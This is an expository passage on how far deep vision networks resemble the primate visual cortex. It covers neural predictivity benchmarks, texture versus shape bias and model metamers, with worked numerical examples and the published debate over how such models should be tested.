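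Training the largest network raised its average correlation with fMRI responses from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. These correlations are unnormalised, so they are not comparable with Brain-Score's normalised figures. The average reached half its final value after about 2 per cent of training. Voxels near V1 reached half their final correlation sooner than those in the prefrontal cortex.

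These findings are compatible with those of Gokce and Schrimpf. A score can rise with scale and still approach a limit, and DINOv3's early gains suggest that most of the improvement comes soon after training starts. The methods also differed, as Gokce and Schrimpf compared classifiers with electrode recordings from four macaque visual areas, whereas Raugel and colleagues compared models trained on unlabelled pictures with fMRI responses from areas extending well beyond the ventral stream. In both studies, the areas further from V1 needed the most training, so a researcher who includes more of them will find that scores keep improving with scale for longer.

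### Two networks that predict a neuron equally well

Even a perfect score would not show that a network's units resemble neurons. Imagine a neuron that responds only to curves, and two networks with two units each. In network A, one unit detects curves and the other detects fur. Each unit in network B mixes the two features:

| Picture | A1 (curves) | A2 (fur) | B1 = A1 + A2 | B2 = A1 + 3 × A2 | Neuron |
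|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Rug | 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Curled-up cat | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Worn teddy bear | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A weighted sum of either network's units perfectly predicts the neuron's responses of 8, 0, 8 and 4. The weights are 2 and 0 for network A, and 3 and −1 for network B. But network B has no curve detector. B1 responds equally to the coin and the rug, and B2 responds three times as strongly to the rug as to the coin.

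The two networks *span the same space*, meaning that any weighted sum of one network's activations can also be written as a weighted sum of the other's. Without a penalty on the weights, a linear fit therefore predicts any neuron equally well from either network. A penalty on large weights would slightly favour network A here, but only because A needs smaller weights to make the same predictions.

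RSA can sometimes distinguish such networks. If we measure the difference between pictures by the straight-line distance between their outputs, the most different pair among the first three pictures is the coin and the rug in network A, but the coin and the cat in network B. RSA could not distinguish the networks, however, if B's units were a rotation of A's.

Limiting the number of units the regression can use makes the test more sensitive to individual units. With one unit allowed, network A still predicts the neuron perfectly, but the better unit in network B has a correlation of only 0.52 with the neuron. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) applies this idea to real recordings. Trained networks were generally better separated from random ones when the regression could use only a few units. In V1, the random network narrowed the gap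 only when the regression could use hundreds of units per neuron.

Accurately predicting one system's activity from another's does not show that the two compute the same thing. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. Whether one network's hidden layer could predict another's depended mostly on the type of solution each had reached, not on whether the two networks computed the same function.

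### Ties between very different networks

If many different networks predict a brain area's responses equally well, their scores cannot be evidence for the features that distinguish one network from the others. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with fMRI recordings of ten people who watched over a thousand three-second videos. The networks included image classifiers, networks trained on captions, and networks trained to predict missing parts of a video.

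The researchers treated a network as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the uncertainty from having only ten people. In most brain areas, several networks tied for first place. V-JEPA 2, a video network that learns without labels, had the highest scores overall, followed closely by CLIP and a network trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene. These networks differ in their training material, purpose and design. Colin Conwell and Michael Bonner, in an abstract from the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025) session, describe such near-equality as a common finding for the human ventral stream.

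A network's neural score can also change substantially while its outputs barely change. Huang and colleagues took a trained vision transformer that led Brain-Score's neural ranking and changed its weights in small steps. They chose steps that barely affected the network's outputs but raised or lowered its match with IT. The score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, while the network's top answer stayed the same for at least 94 per cent of the pictures. This range of 0.101 was wider than the range of about 0.075 across seven different network designs.

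Part of that range comes from fitting the recordings that guided the changes. The range fell to 0.039, about half the spread across designs, on recording sites and pictures that Huang and colleagues had not used to guide the changes. That is still large enough to change a ranking. So when one network scores a few hundredths higher than another, the difference may reflect which of many equally good solutions training happened to reach, rather than the network's design or task.

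### Random networks as predictors

An untrained network's score comes only from its design and the regression. Farahat (2025) reports in a doctoral thesis that sufficiently complex random networks still predict early visual cortex well, but not late visual cortex.

Width partly explains why untrained networks can predict neural responses. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes an experiment in which Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner greatly increased the number of random features in the last layer of untrained networks, then used these features to predict recordings from macaque V4 and IT and from human visual cortex. Convolutional networks matched the brain surprisingly well, but some designs benefited less from widening than others. With a wide layer, the regression can use many random combinations of the image's contents, some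 of which will happen to be useful.

A similar score can also hide what the random network fails to predict. The responses of a brain area vary along several *dimensions*, each a pattern across many voxels. Along one dimension, for example, all the voxels might respond more strongly together, while along another, half might respond more strongly as the rest respond more weakly. A network that predicts the first dimension very well and misses the second can have the same average accuracy as one that predicts both fairly well.

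Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, studied responses in areas V1 to V4 of eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs. They used repeated showings to find which dimensions of each person's responses were reliable, then calculated what fraction of these dimensions a prediction recovered, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. Predictions based on another person's brain responses recovered 96 per cent of the most reliable dimension and 87 per cent of the top ten together.

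A further comparison used 29 cases in which a trained network and a random network of the same design had almost the same accuracy, with an average difference of 0.0024. The trained networks still recovered more of the reliable dimensions, scoring 0.149 higher on average on a scale from 0 to 1. In 23 cases, the difference in recovery was larger than 90 per cent of the differences between equally accurate human brains, and the trained network scored higher in 21 of those.

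Nakamura and colleagues selected these pairs because their scores were close, so the result doesn't mean that random networks usually score as well as trained ones. They also did not test IT, where training makes more difference. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), features shared by many untrained networks explained macaque IT activity significantly less well than features shared by trained ones. A high score for IT is therefore better evidence than a high score for V1 that training produced the match, although it does not identify the units responsible.

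### Digital twins with nearly equal scores

The same problem affects digital twins, such as the one that experimenters used to design images for the mice with two-part neurons.

Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight kinds of twin on recordings from V1 in three mice running freely around an arena. The twins differed only in the part that processes the picture. The researchers then froze each twin and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity to identify which of eight angles a grating had. Chance accuracy was 12.5 per cent.

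| Twin | Correlation with neurons | Contrast test | Orientation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional design | 0.527 | 0.908 | 0.776 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.906 | 0.614 |

The second twin predicted neural responses very slightly better, and the two detected a faint target equally well, but the first contained much more accessible information about orientation. V1 is best known for encoding orientation, so a researcher who used the twins to study orientation could reach different conclusions from each.

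Twins that predicted neural responses better still usually did better on the orientation test, with a correlation of 0.79 across the eight twins. But eight is a small sample, and the SqueezeNet twin departed far from the trend.

### Using another brain as the standard

A noise ceiling shows how well a perfect model could predict a brain. How well one brain predicts another is arguably a better standard, since two people's visual systems also differ. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should count as brain-like only if its internal activity is as similar to a brain's as another brain's is, and that it should also match the brain's behaviour.

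Neural predictivity is too lenient to show whether networks have reached the human level. When Höfling and colleagues used it, the best networks matched or exceeded the agreement between people in almost every brain area. This doesn't mean the networks resemble a human brain more closely than another human brain does, because one person's fMRI responses are noisy and predict poorly, whereas a network has thousands of noiseless features. RSA showed no similar sign that networks had reached the human level.

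Höfling and colleagues therefore added a second requirement. Activity in one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, V2 somewhat less well, and more distant areas in a characteristic pattern. A layer that resembles V1 should have the same pattern, as in this imaginary example:

| Predictor | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area | Correlation with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
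| Layer P | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Layer Q | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.41 |

Both layers predict V1 responses equally well, but only layer P has the same pattern of relationships to the other areas as V1 does. In the real data, these patterns were very stable from person to person, and even the top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. Networks that had tied on the ordinary prediction score differed sharply in how well they matched these patterns.

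Qian, Geisler and Wei, in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared only the activity that matters for a decision. For a pair of categories such as cars and planes, they found the weighted sum of neurons or units that best separates the two. The value of this sum for a picture shows how strongly the activity favours one category. Two observers could classify every picture correctly but differ in which cars they find easy and which they find borderline. The researchers therefore correlated the two observers' values within each category, so that correct classification alone would not produce a correlation.

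The correlation between two macaques was 0.57, while the correlation between macaques and 43 networks trained on ImageNet averaged 0.29. The networks agreed with one another about as well as the monkeys did. More accurate networks matched the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and match. Neither larger training sets nor training the networks to resist deliberately misleading changes to their images closed the gap. These results support the decline that Linsley and colleagues reported. They come from a different measure and from recordings closely related to those in which Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau. The comparison between monkeys used only two animals, with 100 neurons from each.

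The most relevant test for researchers who want to interpret units reverses the prediction. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) used the responses of macaque IT neurons to predict the outputs of network units. The study used 1,320 images of objects such as bears, faces and cars, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). One monkey's neurons predicted another's about as well in either direction, but between networks and monkeys, how well the prediction worked depended on the direction.

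To see how this can happen, suppose that network A in the example with curves and fur had a third unit that detected camera blur, and that the recorded neurons represented only curves and fur. The network would still predict every neuron perfectly, because the regression can give the blur unit a weight of zero. But no weighted sum of the neurons would predict the blur unit. Muzellec and Kar call units that IT can predict "common" and those it cannot "unique", and report that the common units are the ones relevant to behaviour.

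A score for each unit is more useful to an interpreter than a score for a whole layer, but it still comes from a regression. If the recordings included one neuron that responds to curves and another that responds to fur, the regression would predict unit B1 perfectly by combining them, although neither neuron responds as B1 does. The soft matching score would reflect that difference because it pairs units with neurons instead of mixing them.

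## Recognition by texture, and images that only a network finds alike

In the textbook account of the ventral stream, the brain recognises an object by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Many researchers gave the same account of convolutional networks. It fitted the edge filters they found in the first layer, the curve units a few layers up, and the object parts in the images that drove deeper units. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called this account the *shape hypothesis* and tested it against the possibility that networks recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or skin.

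Earlier results had suggested that texture mattered. Networks could still classify pictures in which only the textures were intact, and they did badly on sketches, which preserve shape but not texture. One network was limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's shape, yet its top five guesses included the correct label for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs.

### A cat's outline with elephant skin

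Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 *cue-conflict* images by style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. One image combined a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. A ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

The objects and textures came from pictures that four networks had all classified correctly, so the networks could recognise each cue by itself. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit feedback in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The score is

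shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of images that the person or network classified by shape and N_texture is the number classified by texture.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, so the network design in which researchers found the ten curve units classified images by texture rather than shape in more than two-thirds of the counted decisions.

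The training pictures explain much of this bias. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these pictures. Its shape bias was 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. It also classified pictures more accurately under most kinds of distortion, though not under blur. The network limited to small patches reached a top-five accuracy of only 10 per cent on repainted pictures, even after training on them. A ResNet-50 can evidently learn to use shape, but it can classify ordinary photographs well without doing so.

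### What the score leaves out

The shape-bias score ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose that network P classifies 600 of 1,200 images by shape and 200 by texture, while network Q classifies 60 by shape and 20 by texture. Both have a shape bias of 75 per cent, but Q is wrong about 1,120 images. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues therefore also report accuracy in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). They point out that a network could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every image it would otherwise have classified by texture.

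Shape and texture are also hard to separate. For manufactured objects, the "texture" was often a picture of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles, so it also contained the object's shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples of cue-conflict images in which outlines from the texture picture remain visible.

Style transfer also covers the background with the conflicting texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures raises it on the original images. Some of the effect of retraining may therefore come from learning to ignore the background. Networks still differ from people, who chose the shape despite seeing the same backgrounds, but the shape-bias score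 is a poor measure of how well a network represents shape.

### Shape bias in newer models

Ordinary training still produces texture bias. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders relied mostly on texture on a cue-conflict set of small images, while encoders trained with language guidance relied much more on shape.

Gavrikov and colleagues measured shape bias in vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. When the models chose a category from a list, their shape bias ranged from 53 to 74 per cent, well above ResNet-50's and well below people's. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so we can't infer the shape bias of 2026 vision-language models from these scores.

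Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that adding a language model increases reliance on shape, but their evidence is mixed. They compared each of eleven models with its own image encoder, and only four differed significantly, two with more shape bias and two with less. CLIP's image encoder, which many of the models use, already had a shape bias of about 60 per cent. It differs from ResNet-50 in its design, the amount of its training data and its use of captions in training, any of which could explain its higher shape bias.

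Some networks have come closer to the human level of shape bias. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, cite a vision transformer with 22 billion weights whose shape bias is similar to that of people. The only networks that Gavrikov and colleagues describe as reaching human levels are classifiers built from image generators. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports another approach, in which the training images follow the course of human visual development.

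### Similar preferences, different errors

Two observers can both prefer shape and still fail on different pictures. Researchers measure this with *error consistency*, which uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_observed − p_expected) / (1 − p_expected)

Here p_observed is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and p_expected is the share that would result if their errors were unrelated. If each is right on 80 per cent of the pictures, p_expected is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. Agreement on 84 per cent of the pictures would then give a kappa of 0.5.

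In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) report a value of 0.17 for agreement between people and the ten networks then at the top of Brain-Score, on pictures that kept only the objects' edges. In the example, they would agree on 73 per cent of the pictures instead of the expected 68. Networks trained on much larger sets of pictures, such as CLIP, make somewhat more human-like errors. Wichmann and colleagues consider the texture bias of some newer networks solved, but they describe this improvement in errors only as "at least somewhat better consistency".

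Networks may also use different shape information than people do. Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues with silhouettes, which have no texture inside them. Networks trained on ImageNet recognised some of the silhouettes. They did much worse when the contours were jagged, but were less affected when the parts of the object were in the wrong places. People showed the opposite pattern. The networks seemed to depend on short stretches of contour, which curve units detect, and much less on how the stretches fit together.

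### Matching every unit in a layer

Cue-conflict images test for a difference that the experimenters already suspected. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a test that does not require experimenters to guess the difference in advance. It uses *model metamers*, synthetic images that each produce nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a particular photograph does.

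For example, the edge filter from the beginning outputs 0 for a black patch, a white patch and the mirror image of its preferred border, so these are all metamers for that unit. Metamers for a whole layer have to produce matching outputs in thousands of units at once.

To make one, Feather and colleagues started with an image of random noise and repeatedly changed its pixels to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

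where A is the list of all the layer's outputs for the photograph and A′ is the list for the synthetic image. They took 24,000 steps for each image. The procedure resembles feature visualisation, but it matches the responses of all the units instead of raising the response of one.

Later layers receive only this layer's output, so they also respond to the metamer almost as they do to the photograph, and the network gives both the same label. Later layers cannot recover a difference between images that an earlier layer has discarded, so the set of metamers can only stay the same or grow with depth.

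If a network discards only information that people also ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to recognise its metamers. Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories. Volunteers saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose a category. The experimenters did not ask whether a metamer looked identical to its photograph, because people can notice differences that do not affect recognition.

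Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people usually recognised them. In all ten ordinary networks tested, recognition fell for metamers from deeper layers. It was close to the chance rate of one in sixteen for the last layers, where many of the images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

Texture bias does not explain this failure. Training on repainted ImageNet pictures makes a network rely more on shape, but metamers from networks trained this way were just as hard to recognise as those from ordinary networks. Networks that predict brain responses well also fail. Four of the first five networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th on a neural prediction benchmark, and across 26 networks, benchmark scores did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were.

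### Adversarial training and other networks

Metamers from networks given adversarial training were significantly easier for people to recognise, although those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to a picture that people can't notice but that makes a network give the wrong label. In adversarial training, the computer generates these perturbations as the network trains, and the network learns to label the altered pictures correctly. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not help.

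Resistance to adversarial perturbations is not enough by itself to make a network's metamers recognisable to people, as two modified versions of AlexNet show. One smoothed its activity before reducing the resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other began with fixed Gabor filters modelled on V1 and was trained with noise added to its early responses. The two were equally resistant, but people recognised the smoothed network's metamers much more often. Copying V1's best-known feature therefore helped less than correcting how the network reduced resolution.

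Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50. They were better at recognising metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that people recognised best were also those that other networks recognised best.

Much of the mismatch with people therefore comes from peculiarities of each network rather than from something all networks share and people lack. This limits what the universality claim can support, because networks can have the same edge filters and curve detectors and still discard different information by the time they output a label.

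People might have private invariances too. Nobody can compute the gradient of a brain's activity, so researchers cannot make metamers for a particular person in the same way. *MAME* uses people's perceptual judgements to guide the search instead. Feather and colleagues think private invariances are avoidable, because fairly simple changes to networks reduced them. They acknowledge that passing their test proves little, since a system that copied its input would pass.

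### The case for controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues argue that experiments like these, rather than prediction scores, should decide whether a network works like human vision. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one property of the pictures and check whether the network and people react the same way. Most benchmarks instead give each network an overall score on pictures that vary in many ways at once. Brain-Score includes results from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings, but it averages over the two and so loses the comparison.

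A digital clock can perfectly predict a mechanical one although the two work differently. Similarly, a network can classify images as people do but rely on different features. In one experiment, researchers added pixels to photographs to indicate each photograph's category, and the networks learned to use the pixels instead of the objects, even when the cue was a single pixel almost invisible to people.

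Marin Dujmović and others then compared recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex with a network trained on pictures that contained such a shortcut. For some positions of the added pixels, the network scored as high on representational similarity analysis as networks trained on ImageNet and then on the same pictures without the shortcut. The monkeys had not learned to classify by added pixels, so the high score could not mean that the two systems used the same information.

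Bowers and colleagues also object that benchmarks exclude some useful theories. A psychological model may explain how people recognise objects from their parts and how those parts are arranged, but get no score because it cannot take a photograph as input. People easily notice when a part moves from above a line to below it, whereas networks confused the two arrangements even after training on such relations. Bowers and colleagues conclude that researchers should build models to explain findings like this one.

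### The replies

In commentary published with the article, James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others replied that Bowers and colleagues had not offered a better model. They argued that a theory of vision must eventually work on real images, and that separate models for separate laboratory effects cover almost none of the images people can see.

They also turned one of the disputed findings into a benchmark, using an experiment on how people perceive the overall arrangement of a shape. Some networks matched the human data as closely as the noise in the data allowed. Two other papers that the article had cited contained no human data, so they could not show that networks differ from people. This is a strong reply to the claim that networks account for almost no psychological results, but in making it they accept that specific experiments are a fair test.

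Tal Golan and colleagues went further and argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, not a single hypothesis. On this view, a failed test counts against a particular network, and "each shortcoming drives improvement". They give the example of texture bias, whose discovery led researchers to develop several training methods that reduce it. They also reject the need to choose between benchmarks and controlled experiments, because a good model should do well on both.

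Wichmann and colleagues similarly call any difference between people and networks "a snapshot in time". They note that many of the psychological effects on the list also lack a successful traditional model that works on images. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for studying the whole system as well as individual effects.

*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) is less optimistic about the trend. It argues that the mismatch with human strategies is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate, and that reversing it will require different data and learning methods. In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues agreed that networks will have an important part in modelling human vision, but still disagreed about how to test the likeness and about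 the value of other kinds of model.

Golan's reply persuasively defends neural networks as a way to study vision. It is less useful for explaining one trained network, because a more human-like successor leaves that network unchanged. Using findings about people or monkeys to interpret it still requires evidence from the network itself.

### Familiar units behind unfamiliar decisions

A correct description of a unit can go with a mistaken account of the network's decisions. Imagine a network with separate units for cat outlines, elephant outlines, cat fur and elephant skin. A picture of a cat with elephant skin raises the cat-outline and elephant-skin units to 10 and leaves the others at 0. The scores depend on the weights that follow:

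| Weight on outlines | Weight on textures | Cat score | Elephant score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | Elephant |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 10 | Cat |

All four units have the same tuning curves in both cases. A researcher who studied only the units would find outline detectors in both networks and might conclude that both recognise cats by shape.

Gavrikov and colleagues raised the shape bias of one vision-language model from 49 to 72 per cent by changing only the wording of the question, with little effect on accuracy. The image encoder receives only the picture, so its units respond the same way whatever the question. Bowers and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that first learned to rely on shape and then learned to classify new objects that could be sorted by either shape or another feature, such as the colour of one segment. It relied on the other feature even when 49 of its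 50 layers stayed fixed.

Researchers could test how much the curve units in InceptionV1 contribute to recognizing a cat by ablating those units and repeating the cue-conflict test. If the network then classified fewer images by shape and about as many by texture, the units would contribute to recognition by shape.

Metamers complicate descriptions of individual units. Because a metamer matches a photograph across a whole layer, each unit in that layer responds almost identically to both images. A late-layer unit that responds strongly to a photograph of a dog's head will also respond strongly to that layer's metamer of the photograph, which may look like noise to people. "Dog-head detector" may still describe the unit's responses to ordinary photographs well, but it won't predict the unit's response to every image.

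Feature visualisation can hide this problem, because researchers often constrain the images to be smooth or natural-looking. When Feather and colleagues added a smoothness constraint to the metamers of an ordinary AlexNet, people recognised them more often, though the network had not changed. If a feature visualisation shows a clear dog's head, some of that clarity may therefore come from the constraint rather than the unit.
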